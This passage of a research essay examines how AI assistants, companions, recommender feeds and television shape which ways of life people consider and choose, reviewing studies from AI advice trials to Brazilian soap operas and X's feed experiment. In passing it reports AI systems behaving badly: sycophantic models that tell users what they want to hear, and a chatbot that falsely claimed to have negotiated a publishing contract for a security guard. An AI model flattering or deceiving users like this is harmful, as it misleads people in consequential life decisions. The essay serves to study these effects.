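Suppose an eighteen-year-old in a fishing town asks an assistant what she could do after leaving school. The typical answer might list university, an apprenticeship, a job, a year abroad and the armed forces. Perhaps one reply in a hundred includes joining a religious order. If she asks ten times in fresh conversations, her chance of seeing the religious order at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. Thousands of other school leavers who ask the same question will get much the same five suggestions.

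Research on other subjects suggests that typical answers repeatedly include things users did not ask about. Stanford GSB describes a study of financial advice in which 83% of the AI's responses mentioned liquidity, meaning how easily savings can be turned into cash, although only 6% of users had raised it. The University of Bath's *Why mental health advice often adds to your to-do list* (2025) reports that mental health advice suggests adding an activity far more often than giving one up. A person who asks how to feel better may therefore hear about yoga and journaling but not about a life with fewer commitments. The Bath researchers found the same tendency in conversations between people and in social media posts, so the AI did not introduce it.

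The school leaver's profile narrows the answer further. If it records that she once asked for help with biology homework and worried about money, the assistant may put nursing near the top. This is sensible, but the profile contains only what she has typed, so it leaves out the summers she spent on her aunt's boat unless she mentioned them.

She then asks a follow-up question about nursing, and each reply becomes part of the text from which the model writes the next one. Suppose the first of ten equally long replies divides its space equally among five ways of life and the other nine are all about nursing. Nursing then has an exposure share of 92% and the other four have 2% each. The entropy is 0.39 and the effective number is about 1.5. If she asks whether she would be good at nursing, a sycophantic model is likely to say yes.

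A careers adviser would also follow up the subject that interested her, so none of this makes the conversation worse than a talk with one. She may learn more about nursing from ten replies than from a month of scrolling a feed. She can also reopen the choice just by asking what the assistant has left out or which lives would suit someone who dislikes hospitals, though she has to think of asking. The example is hypothetical, and researchers have mostly studied its steps separately, on questions about money, entertainment and relationships.

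### Agents that choose for people

Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, examined what happens when AI makes choices for people instead of just advising them. They distinguished *distinctiveness*, or how unpopular a person's choices are with everyone else, from *diversity*, or how widely one person's choices range.

Their first study used the Facebook records of 1,000 Americans, collected by an application that ran from 2007 to 2012. The researchers drew 100 pages that each user followed and grouped them into 50 pairs, such as Beyoncé and a page called Grilling Out. GPT-4o picked a page from each pair, both as a generic agent and as a personalised one. The generic agent received no information about the user. The personalised agent received the user's age and gender, ten other pages the user followed, and a 20-line description that GPT-4o had written earlier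 from the user's status updates. For a human baseline, the researchers picked one page from each pair at random. They dropped about 8,000 of the 50,000 pairs because at least one agent, usually the generic one, had failed to pick just one page.

In the second study, 348 people browsed catalogues of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts and chose at least ten items from each. A generic and a personalised agent then chose the same number from the same catalogues. The personalised agent worked from a 20-line summary of the participant's ChatGPT history. The participants' choices are a better baseline because they and the agents chose from the same options.

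The researchers measured topical and psychological diversity. Topical diversity is the entropy of a person's choices across categories such as sport or music, divided by its maximum possible value. Psychological diversity is high in the Facebook study when the chosen pages attract followers with different personalities, and in the catalogue study when the embeddings of the chosen items lie far apart. The table gives each agent's difference from the human baseline in Cohen's d, which expresses the difference in standard deviations. Researchers often call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

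| Agent | Distinctiveness | Topical diversity | Psychological diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook pages, generic | −0.21 | −0.21 | +0.12 |
| Facebook pages, personalised | −0.08 | −0.31 | −0.09 |
| Catalogues, generic | −2.20 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| Catalogues, personalised | +0.74 | no clear difference | −0.18 |

The generic agent sent people towards the same popular titles, most strongly in the catalogues. The personalised agent kept people much more distinct from one another, and in the catalogues it chose less popular items than people had chosen for themselves. But it narrowed the range of each person's choices. A platform with this pattern has a high effective number for the whole group and a low one for each user.

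The narrowing is less certain than the paper's summary suggests. The Facebook study compared the agents' choices with a random draw. Anyone choosing between the pages by a consistent preference, including the users themselves, would probably have made a narrower selection than a random one. The catalogue study used real choices as its baseline and found that personalisation reduced only psychological diversity, and only slightly.

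Distinctiveness and diversity fell further when an agent picked items one at a time instead of all at once. They also fell further when a personalised agent worked from a person's earlier choices in the same field, such as the films she had picked, instead of a general description. An assistant has both features if it answers a question about careers by suggesting one thing after another, based on earlier questions about careers. In most versions, agents did not give people with unusually varied tastes more varied selections than they gave other people.

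By contrast, changing only the order in which the site displayed its 150 titles made almost no difference to what participants chose. They could still see every title. A school leaver who receives five suggestions cannot see the rest of the catalogue, but she makes the final decision, whereas the agents in the study decided alone. Matz and colleagues call for research on such intermediate cases. They tested only OpenAI's models, and choosing a film is a much smaller decision than choosing a way of life.

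### How often people act on AI advice

Many people say they follow personal advice from AI assistants. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a UK AI Security Institute trial in which 2,302 British adults talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a question about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal question said they had followed the advice. The model also made suggestions to the control group, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed them. Many people will therefore act on a chatbot's suggestion even if they did not come for advice.

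People who discussed careers followed the advice somewhat less often than those who discussed health (64.8% against 73.0%). Software rated each suggestion by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was, and participants followed more than 60% of suggestions even in the upper categories. Giving the model personal information raised the rate of following advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Luettgau and colleagues detected no lasting benefit from following the advice, since well-being after two to three weeks was the same in the advice groups as among those who had chatted about hobbies.

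All these rates are self-reported, and some participants may have wanted to seem cooperative. Medical records are less prone to this bias. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment that gave a random group of patients access to a health chatbot. Only 17% used it, yet in the months after the experiment, diagnostic testing was still 1.6 percentage points higher among patients who had been offered access. A reduction in prescribing faded. Patients with access were also less satisfied and said they were less likely to follow medical advice. So a conversation with a chatbot can change what happens in a clinic. Neither trial examined whether people changed careers or moved to a new town.

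Evidence is mixed on how much personal information makes messages more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues review political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in which fitting arguments to a person's background or initial opinion had a small effect compared with the model's size, training and rhetorical strategy. They also cite earlier work led by Matz, in which ChatGPT's messages were considerably more persuasive when matched to people's personalities or politics. In Akbulut and colleagues' own trial, both personalised groups were at first less willing than the control group to take the model's advice. The researchers suggest that people dislike it when a stranger already seems to know them. Willingness rose in every group over the five days, fastest in the group whose model had the survey profile.

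### The companion as adviser and as alternative

When a user asks an AI companion whether to join a choir or move in with her boyfriend, she is asking about choices that could leave her less time for the companion. Spending her evenings with it is itself a way to live, so the companion is one of her options, which is seldom true of a careers adviser, even one who favours certain professions. The companion's maker also usually earns more if she keeps using it.

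Experience with one kind of partner can also change whom people want to turn to next. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that asked participants whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI chatbot or another participant. The researchers then assigned partners at random for a five-minute text conversation. The AI received higher ratings than the human partner for empathy and enjoyment only among participants who had asked for an AI. A language model rated the AI's replies as equally empathic whether or not the participant had wanted an AI, which suggests that the difference lay in how people experienced the replies.

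Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, against 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The assigned partner had this effect whether people had originally wanted the AI or a human. But the counts in the paper imply that most of the difference came from the conversations with humans. About 68% of the people who got the AI had wanted one beforehand, so that share hardly rose. Among those who got a human, about 62% had wanted the AI, and that share fell by almost 17 percentage points. Every participant had a conversation, so the experiments cannot show how many would have changed their minds without one. Still, five minutes with a stranger seems to have influenced people at least as much as five minutes with a chatbot, although in daily life the chatbot is available at any hour.

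A longer study with OpenAI had similar results. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Among those told to discuss personal topics, the share who would choose an AI for personal matters rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3% (participants could pick both). Among those free to choose their topics, the share for AI rose from 24.9% to 34.4%. It barely changed among those who discussed impersonal topics, so use of the software alone does not explain the shift. Shi and colleagues note that they recorded stated preferences, not whom people later turned to. In the short experiments, the human was also a stranger, not a friend.

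AI models seem to compete more strongly with human relationships when they agree with the user. Over three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues had Americans discuss personal dilemmas with an agreeing, neutral or challenging model, while a fourth group used no model. People with the agreeing model became nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They spent no less time with other people, but they rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Such a user would therefore still have the choir and the boyfriend, but they would compare slightly worse with the companion. The researchers chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, so the effects may be smaller in ordinary conversation.

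Akbulut and colleagues also found that after five days of AI advice, people in the control group and in the group whose model had a memory were less comfortable asking other people for advice than before. People whose model had a survey profile remained as comfortable asking friends and experts, perhaps because that model seemed more like a machine. All three groups talked to an AI, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of thinking about difficult relationships for a week.

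Much less is known about heavy companion use. The trials gave people a few minutes a day with a model chosen by researchers, which is very different from spending every evening with a companion of one's own. Ibrahim and colleagues cite surveys that link frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression, but people who are already anxious or depressed may seek out such conversations.

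One company can also sell a companion service to another. The buyer would take over a companion that users already trust, perhaps along with a record of what they have confided in it. The buyer could then change what the companion recommends while keeping its name and manner. If a user has built her days around the companion, the buyer would also gain some control over how she lives.

### Opting, converting and drifting

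Edna Ullmann-Margalit's mid-1980s essay *Opting* describes three ways people enter a new life. A person *opts* when she chooses between alternatives she considers viable, knowing that the choice will transform her beliefs and values and that she cannot undo it. She continues to think about the life she rejected and judges how the chosen one has turned out by comparing the two. Someone who *converts* also knows that her life is about to change, but feels she has no alternative. Someone who *drifts* makes a series of small decisions and realises only later that together they settled the course of her life.

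*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that AI can make drifting or converting look like opting. The user considers the options she is given and decides, so she appears to have made a choice. But the software has already determined which futures seem realistic and desirable, and she has had little chance to test or question them. Ji thinks this can happen even when she has plenty of options.

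The main example is a man in Guangdong who worked twelve-hour shifts as a security guard and wrote poems in his spare time. A chatbot praised them at length over several months. It then told him it had negotiated a publishing contract, with an advance of 100,000 yuan and a 30% royalty, and sent him to a real place in his town to meet an agent and sign. No agent came. He printed more than five hundred pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

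False statements explain most of what went wrong for the security guard, who would have had a book deal if the contract had been real. Ji's other example is a student who chooses computer science because AI makes the degree look valuable, but AI then takes over much of the entry-level work. Nobody need have lied to the student for the forecast to be wrong, and people chose professions that later declined because of bad forecasts long before AI existed.

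A better test is a case where everything the assistant says is true. The school leaver in the fishing town could receive ten accurate replies about nursing, then a list of courses, then help with her application. She never decides against an apprenticeship, because the subject does not come up again. Each step is small and reasonable, and by the end she has drifted into a profession. If asked, she might say she had considered her options. Correcting the assistant's facts would not help, so Ji has identified a problem beyond bad advice, though neither of the paper's examples isolates it.

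The same could happen with a helpful aunt, and Ji accepts that families, teachers and markets always shape what people aspire to. Ji says AI differs because it turns a slow, uncertain process into a quick, closed path. That is plausible when a conversation goes from a vague question to a finished application in an evening, but Ji doesn't provide a way to measure how closed a path is or data on how often this happens. The paper also describes converting as coercion, which is harsher than Ullmann-Margalit's idea that a person merely feels she has no alternative.

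People do not opt very well without AI either. Ullmann-Margalit doubted that anyone could opt rationally in the strict sense, because the choice changes the values by which the person will later judge it. A later version of her essay, *Big Decisions* (2006), mentions a man who hesitated to have children because he feared becoming boring like his friends. He had a child and did become boring, but he was happy. His later approval does not settle whether he chose well, because by then he had become the kind of person he had not wanted to be.

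She suggested breaking a big decision into smaller, reversible ones, such as teaching abroad for a term before taking a permanent post. An assistant could help by finding the school leaver a week's work on a hospital ward and another on a building site. This would look much like drifting, except that the school leaver would know what she was testing. Someone reading a transcript of the conversation might not be able to tell whether she knew.

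Ji proposes three duties for those who build and deploy such systems. First, they should state what a prediction leaves unknown about a person's future life and which alternatives the system makes less visible. Second, they should fit advice to the person's circumstances, including how well she could withstand a mistake. Third, they should help people return to options that earlier advice had closed off, for instance by keeping a record of the assumptions behind that advice. These duties would apply even if every statement were accurate, which is the proposal's main addition to existing rules against deception.

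### Portrayals made for one viewer

The security guard's chatbot had in effect invented a life for him as a published poet with an agent. Nobody was offering him that life, and the portrayal fitted only him. Generated images and films can also show a person a life invented for them, including its faces, voices and houses.

A generated film about farming can be made without a real farmer. Even a heavily edited conventional film usually has one, whom a viewer could visit or who might later admit that the farm lost money. A generated film can also be tailored to the viewer: if she dislikes early mornings, the farmer can get up at nine, and if she worries about loneliness, friends can visit every evening. A life that nobody has led provides none of the evidence that Mill expected from experiments in living, however convincing it looks. Since other viewers see different versions, she also cannot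 easily check her impressions against theirs.

Invented lives also distort measures of variety. Suppose a viewer divides her attention equally among four ways of life open to her, which gives an effective number of 4. If a generator adds six lives that nobody leads and she now divides her attention equally among all ten, the effective number rises to 10, but the share of her attention that goes to lives open to her falls from 100% to 40%.

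Generated portrayals could also be more informative than filmed ones. In the model by Della Lena and colleagues, people learn their own tastes faster from experiences that separate features that usually appear together. If every available film about rural life features inherited money, a generator could make one about a couple struggling to pay for feed. It could also include the nurse's own salary and commute in a portrayal of the cooperative farm. But she would still be learning what she likes to watch, and she might not like doing the work herself. The trials of AI advice used text or voice and did not test generated films, so the arguments on both sides currently rest on what the technology can do, not on measured effects.

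### People with few advisers

Someone with a well-informed family and a good school can treat an assistant's answer as one opinion among several. For others, it may be the only informed answer they get, and it should be compared with what they would otherwise have heard.

The advice AI gives seems fairly good. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) describes two studies, with 210 participants in total, in which experts compared AI advice with the top-voted advice on Reddit. The experts ranked the AI advice higher overall and for effectiveness and warmth, but they judged only the text, not what happened to people who followed it. In MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice*, Taha Choukhmane reports that following such advice would bring people's saving and spending closer to the recommendations of standard economic models, although the advice also reflects biases in what users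 type. In the study that Stanford GSB describes, around 40% of the people who wrote the questions had less than $10,000 in savings, so a human financial adviser would be an expensive alternative for them.

An assistant also makes it easier to ask about a life that one's family disapproves of. In the surveys by Shi and colleagues, people expected an AI to be much less judgemental than a human stranger and more likely to keep a confidence. A girl whose relatives all married at nineteen can ask how women become sailors without anyone at home knowing. The company that stores the conversation may be a greater risk to her than gossip.

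People also follow advice that doesn't confirm what they already had in mind. Luettgau and colleagues found that participants were more likely to act on suggestions that had surprised them, though this is a correlation. The generic agent in the catalogue study chose from a wider range of topics than people did for themselves, but it did so by picking popular titles. An assistant modelled on it might therefore introduce the girl to several well-known professions without mentioning the sea.

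Researchers at Stanford can modify models to make them less sycophantic, and even having a model begin its reply with the words "wait a minute" makes it more critical (Stanford University, 2026). This could help a person who has nobody else to question her plans.

But the people who stand to gain the most are also the most at risk. Ji points out that the same recommendation can be one input among several for a well-supported user and the main picture of the future for someone with few trusted guides and little room for error. The security guard had hardly anyone else who would discuss his poems at length. A friend in publishing could have quickly told him that the contract was not real.

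## Whether seeing a way of life changes how people live

The trials of AI advice followed people for only a few weeks, and the audits of feeds recorded what the software showed but not how people then lived. Television is old enough for researchers to check whether people who saw a way of life on screen later took it up. The best studies use cases in which something unrelated to people's wishes, such as the reach of a transmitter or a random draw, determined who saw what. Just comparing viewers with non-viewers could mislead, because people who already want a small family may prefer programmes about small families.

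### Small families on Brazilian television

At the birth rates of 1970, a Brazilian woman would have had 5.8 children over her lifetime. By 1991 the figure was 2.9. The government had no policy to reduce births, and for a time advertising contraceptives was illegal. Over the same two decades, the share of households with a television rose from 8% to 81%, and people of all classes watched the evening soap operas, or *novelas*, of one network, Rede Globo.

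In *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2008), La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea examined whether the novelas contributed to the decline. They coded 115 novelas that Globo broadcast between 1965 and 1999 in its two most popular slots. Among the leading female characters under 50, 72% had no children and 21% had one. Part of the reason was that a novela usually follows four or five families, and large families would mean too many characters. Some of the writers also opposed the military government and used their plots to spread new ideas, including women's independence. The novelas made small families prominent without explicitly discussing family planning.

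The portrayal of small families was also flattering. In an earlier focus group, women used photographs and drawings to depict television families as small, rich and happy, and ordinary families as poor and unhappy, with more children. A viewer who liked the television families could not easily tell whether their size or their wealth appealed to her.

Globo's signal spread gradually. It reached 4 of Brazil's 3,659 census areas in 1970, about 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991, and governments awarded broadcasting licences largely as political favours. The researchers could therefore compare the change in births after the signal reached an area with the change over the same years in areas that had not gained it. For women aged 15 to 49, they estimated

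birth = β × Globo + controls + area effect + year effect

Birth is 1 if a woman has a child in a given year and 0 otherwise, and Globo is 1 if the signal had reached her area at least nine months before that year. The area effect accounts for lasting differences between places, and the year effect accounts for the national decline in births. The controls include age, existing children, marriage, schooling and wealth. β is the change in births associated with the signal after these adjustments.

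A woman's chance of giving birth in a given year was an estimated 0.55 percentage points lower where she could receive Globo. The average chance was 9.4%, so this was a fall of about 6%, roughly what the researchers would expect from two more years of schooling. The effect on women who watched was probably larger, since many households within reach of the signal had no television.

Even so, most of the national decline had other causes. Women aged 15 to 49 had borne an average of 2.98 children in 1970 and 2.36 in 1991. The arrival of the Globo signal lowered the average by about 0.03, or 5% of that decline. In a separate estimate, each further year of coverage lowered it by 0.01, so the contribution could be several times larger in areas that had received Globo for a decade.

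Women under 25 showed no clear response. The yearly chance of a birth fell by 0.9 percentage points among women aged 25 to 34, from an average of 13.5%, and by 0.7 points among those aged 35 to 44, from 5.7%. This fits a pattern of women starting families at the usual age but stopping sooner. The response was strongest in poor and less educated households. It shrank with each year of schooling the head of the household had, and the estimates imply that it disappeared at about eight years. La Ferrara and colleagues suggest that educated people already knew of small families from reading or from their acquaintances. If so, a portrayal changes behaviour most when people have encountered few other examples of the way of life it shows.

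Globo reached the more developed areas first, which already had lower fertility. If births had also been falling faster there, the method would wrongly attribute that faster decline to the television signal. But the extra decline began only after the signal arrived, and Globo's future arrival did not predict current births. The decline appeared very quickly, however, which is a little surprising if novelas worked by slowly changing how many children people wanted.

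To test whether the novelas themselves had an influence, rather than television in general, the researchers compared the names of schoolchildren born mostly in 1994 with those of the main characters in that year's novelas. In 33% of areas with the signal, at least one of the twenty most popular names belonged to a character. In areas without the signal, the figure was 8.5%, or four of the 47 in the sample. Although that group is small, the gap is too large to be explained by chance. Parents were evidently watching the novelas and taking names from them, although choosing a name is a much smaller decision than choosing to have no more children.

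The arrival of SBT, a rival network that relied heavily on Mexican and American programmes, had no significant effect on births. This is only weak evidence that the two networks' effects differed, because few areas received SBT without Globo and the margin of error is wide enough to include an effect as large as Globo's. The heroines' ages are more informative. Globo's effect was about 0.3 points larger among women within four years of the age of a leading character from the previous year. Those ages rose and fell from year to year, so a steady national trend cannot easily explain the pattern.

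### Cable television in Indian villages

In *The Power of TV*, Jensen and Oster (2009) studied rural India, where cable and satellite channels were bringing people news of "other ways of life". They used surveys of 180 villages from 2001 to 2003, when 21 of the villages first got cable. After cable arrived, women were less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife and less likely to want their next child to be a son. They also had more say in household decisions and fewer pregnancies, and more children went to school. According to NBER's *Cable Television Raises Women's Status in India*, Jensen and Oster think viewers may copy behaviour that looks desirable without anyone asking them to.

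Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reanalysed the study. They reproduced most of the results from the original data and code, but several conclusions became weaker. Jensen and Oster had reported that one of the six questions about wife beating concerned a wife whose family fails to provide jewellery or money, but the interviewers had asked about a wife who takes household money and misuses it. Without this question, the effect on tolerance of violence shrank by a third and was only marginally significant. It disappeared when Iversen and Palmer-Jones counted only women who rejected beating in every situation. The results on women's autonomy held up better, although they too depended on which questions went into the index. The evidence on schooling was too weak to support the original claim.

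A more basic problem is that only 21 villages gained cable. With so few, the study had little chance of detecting effects of the size it reported, and a significant result from such a study is more likely than usual to be a false positive. The changes also appeared within a year, which made Iversen and Palmer-Jones suspect that something else was changing in those villages at the same time.

They also found that cable had practically no effect on women without any education, who made up 53.8% of the sample. In Brazil, the least educated had responded most. Lack of exposure doesn't fully explain the difference. Among uneducated Indian women with no television at home, 38% watched at least once a week in villages with cable, against 7% in villages without it. Perhaps cable showed these women other ways of life without giving them the means to take them up. That might explain why their autonomy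 did not increase, but not why their views on violence stayed the same.

### Films about people like the viewer

In a randomised trial, researchers decide who sees what, so they need not account for why a signal reached one village before another. *The Future in Mind* (Bernard, Dercon and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Doba, a poor, mountainous district of Ethiopia. The researchers made short documentaries about people from similar areas who had escaped poverty through farming or business. They invited some households to watch these films and others to watch an Ethiopian entertainment programme, and interviewed a third group without showing them anything. The trial covered 2,112 people in 64 villages, and the researchers traced 96% of the households five years later.

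By then, people in the households invited to the documentaries were working about an hour a day longer on their own farms. Adults had averaged five hours of farming a day at the start. The households owned 20% more tools and 29% more durable goods, spent about 36% more on their children's education, and reported 1.5 fewer weeks of food shortage a year. Among children who were of school age at the time of the screening, twice as many had finished primary school. Total household consumption did not change. The entertainment programme had no effect, so the outing itself was not the cause.

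Bernard and colleagues attribute the results to higher aspirations. People who had seen the documentaries hoped to earn and own more and to give their children more schooling, while their patience, attitude to risk and beliefs about the returns to farm technology did not change. Most of the measured changes concern how people farmed, not whether they left farming. The films seem to have helped people imagine a better version of a familiar way of life, and the children's schooling may later give them access to other ways of life.

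The researchers warn against expecting such large effects elsewhere. No household in the trial owned a television at the start, and 62% of people watched one about once a year, if ever, so a single film could be a large part of what a person had seen about other lives. The typical user of the Chinese video platform described earlier watches about 120 videos a day, so one more documentary would barely change her exposure shares. Bernard and colleagues also say that other attempts to raise aspirations, which had shorter follow-ups, had mixed results.

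In *Role models in movies*, Riley (2021) randomly assigned 1,500 secondary school students in Kampala, Uganda's capital, to watch one of two films shortly before their national exams. *Queen of Katwe* tells the true story of Phiona Mutesi, a girl from the city's slums who becomes a chess champion. The other film was a fantasy adventure about children with strange powers. Of the students taking lower secondary exams a week later, 85% of those who had seen *Queen of Katwe* passed mathematics, compared with 73% of the others. Among girls, the failure rate was 18% for those who had seen it and 32% for the others. The film had no effect on their other compulsory subjects or on overall scores.

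The older students, who took their exams about a month after the film, scored 0.13 standard deviations higher overall. Girls in this group were 15 percentage points more likely to apply to a public university, which closed the gap with boys. Among the younger students, girls who had seen the film were more likely to stay at school. The film cost about $5 per student to show, including transport. But Riley had only administrative records and could not tell whether the film had raised the students' ambitions, convinced them that school pays, or weakened a belief that girls are bad at mathematics.

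Similarity between viewer and character matters in several of these studies. The Brazilian effect was larger when the heroine was close to the viewer's age, and Bernard and colleagues chose to film people from areas like Doba. Riley cites an experiment in Madagascar in which role models improved students' test scores only if they came from poor backgrounds like the students' own. A system that can recommend similar people to each user might therefore have more influence than a broadcast, though none of these studies used a recommender system.

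### Switching X's feed on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on a personalised feed. In 2023, X users could choose between "For you", where an algorithm selected and ordered posts, and "Following", which showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The researchers randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

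Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore measured the effect of switching the algorithm on for the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, and of switching it off for the other 3,759. The table gives the effects in percentage points, relative to people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

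| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching on are statistically significant, and none of those of switching off are. The share of people following a conservative account rose from 8.0% to 11.7%. These figures come from only 556 people who let the researchers look up the accounts they followed, so the difference between the groups is about ten people. Neither switch changed which party people identified with, how hostile they felt towards the other party, or their wellbeing.

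The algorithm changed what users saw in ways that fit these results. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts each participant would have seen on each feed. Posts by news organisations were 58% less common on the algorithmic feed, while posts by political activists were 27% more common. Conservative posts were about 20% more common and liberal posts about 3% more common.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the small effect of switching off the algorithm to the accounts people followed while using it. The algorithm shows users posts by activists, and some users follow those activists, whose posts then appear in the chronological feed too. Among people who began on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm later had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who stayed on the chronological feed throughout. This estimate comes from a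 small group who ran the extension again at the end.

An experiment can miss an effect of this kind. Suppose the hospital nurse follows 50 accounts that post equally often, and two of them belong to rich families, so those families make up 4% of her chronological feed. The algorithm then recommends many more rich families, and over a year she follows eight of them. Rich families now make up 20% of her algorithmic feed and 17% of her chronological one (10 of 58 accounts). If researchers switch the algorithm off at this point, the share falls only from 20% to 17%, and they will probably find no change in what she thinks or wants. To see the algorithm's influence, they would need to compare against the 4% she started from.

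The asymmetry may also be due to differences between the users. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more often had a college education and used X more for news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but the researchers acknowledge that these users may also have differed in personality, such as in how much control they wanted over what they saw. The experiment did not randomly assign anyone to follow or unfollow activists, so it supports the explanation based on followed accounts but does not prove it.

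The results also seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved. So the algorithm may have strengthened leanings people already had more than it converted anyone. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks it did so by amplifying engaging posts rather than by direct ideological persuasion.

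### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

In a large earlier experiment, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones during the 2020 American election campaign. According to Gauthier and colleagues, these users spent less time on the platforms and saw substantially different political content, but their attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

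This result is consistent with the one from X. Meta's experiment switched an algorithm off for people who had been using it, and doing the same on X had no detectable effect on attitudes either. Polarisation didn't change in either experiment. The results differ only because the X experiment also included people who had not been using the algorithm, and it was their views that changed. The Meta result therefore shows that a few months without the algorithm does little to established users, but not how much the algorithm had influenced them before the experiment began.

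Experiments in which people leave a platform are consistent with this reading. Leaving removes the accounts they follow as well as the algorithm. When researchers paid people to leave Facebook in 2018, political polarisation fell. A similar experiment in 2020 found fewer votes for Trump, on balance, but the result did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

Changes to an established feed can still affect people if they are precise enough. In another experiment, researchers used a browser extension to move hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down within X's algorithmic feed, and this changed how users felt about the opposing party. Switching to a chronological feed is much less precise. It removes some political material and brings back other material, and the two effects may partly cancel out.

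Another possible explanation is that the platforms differ. X's algorithm favoured conservative posts in the summer of 2023, and Facebook's may not have had a comparable slant in 2020. Only an experiment that switches on the algorithm for new users of Facebook or Instagram could distinguish this explanation from the one about followed accounts. X's feed has also changed since 2023, so the effect may be a different size in the version whose code the company released in 2026.

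### From broadcasts to personalised feeds

The television and film studies measure births, schooling and work, which are parts of a way of life, but everyone within reach of Globo could watch the same novela. The X experiment tests personalised selection, but measures only its effect on political opinions over seven weeks. Applying either kind of result to the other case requires an assumption about how the effects change when the selection differs from person to person.

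Personalisation could make portrayals more influential by matching them to the viewer. It could also make them less influential by reducing shared viewing. A novela with tens of millions of viewers gives neighbours something to discuss and a shared idea of what is normal. Iversen and Palmer-Jones report that in India, women in homes without a television also gained some autonomy after cable arrived, perhaps because they watched elsewhere or picked up new ideas from women who had watched. If a woman whose feed is full of childless heroines lives next door to someone whose feed is full of large families, neither will find much support for what she has seen.

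The lack of any change in partisanship on X is also hard to interpret. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that deep identities may take much longer to shift than views on current issues. A religious vocation or a wish for children is probably more like party identity than like an opinion about a foreign president. A seven-week experiment could therefore miss a real effect on such commitments, although the X results provide no evidence of one. In Brazil, years of exposure to television changed something as personal as family size, but only modestly and mostly among people with little schooling.

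The asymmetry may well apply to ways of life too, where reversing a choice is often harder than unfollowing an account. Someone who moves to a city after months of watching videos about city life finds a job, makes friends and signs a lease there. Turning off her recommendations afterwards will not give her the life she would have had without them, so a study that begins then will find that the feed makes no difference.

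### A study that would join the two

To measure how personalised selection affects the way people live, researchers would need to start before the selection does. They could recruit young people opening their first account on a platform and randomly assign them to a personalised feed, a chronological one, or a personalised feed that guarantees some exposure to ways of life they would otherwise rarely see. With the participants' consent, software would record what share of each person's exposure went to each way of life. The researchers would then follow them for perhaps ten years through records of education, employment, address, marriage and births, and ask them at intervals which ways of life they had considered.

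Such a study would have to be large. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each of two groups is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group with some outcome. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level of significance. To detect an effect on births as large as Globo's, from 9.4% to 8.85% in one year, each group would need about 43,000 women. Ten years of records would reduce that number considerably. A rise from 30% to 33% in the share of school leavers who start an apprenticeship would need about 3,800 people per group. By comparison, the part of the X experiment that found an effect had about 600.

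Friends would complicate the comparison. If a girl on the personalised feed decides to become a sailor and takes along her best friend, who is on the chronological feed, the friend's decision would count as a result of the chronological feed. Researchers could reduce this problem by assigning whole schools or towns to the same kind of feed, as the placement of Globo's transmitters did by accident, but they would need even more participants.

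A platform could produce some of this evidence without recruiting anyone. It could introduce a new feed in one region after another, in random order, and let independent researchers link the dates to public records. The researchers could then compare regions as La Ferrara and colleagues compared areas of Brazil. They would still need exposure data from at least a sample of users to tell which portrayals had caused any differences, because regional records would not show what each person had seen.

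## How an alternative can be shown and still not get a fair hearing

Exposure shares don't measure how each way of life is portrayed, so two ways of life can each get half of a person's attention while the presentation as a whole favours one of them.

*Choice architecture* is the order, defaults, comparisons and effort that a curator builds into how options are presented. *Framing* means describing or depicting the same option in a way that changes how people judge it. "Six in ten people who leave are still away after five years" and "four in ten people who leave are back within five years" report the same fact, but the second makes leaving sound like a mistake.

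Suppose the fishing town's council wants its young people to stay. It commissions an AI guide for school leavers and sets two rules: the guide must cover both staying and leaving, and it must make no false statements. The council can follow both rules and still influence what the school leavers decide.

### Staying or leaving

The crudest method is token inclusion. When asked about the future, the guide gives 980 words on life in the town and 20 on leaving. Anyone who measures exposure will notice, because the shares are 98% and 2% and the effective number is 1.1. But the council can still truthfully say that its guide mentions both lives. A brief mention may even make the school leaver less likely to think seriously about leaving than no mention would, if she feels she has already considered it.

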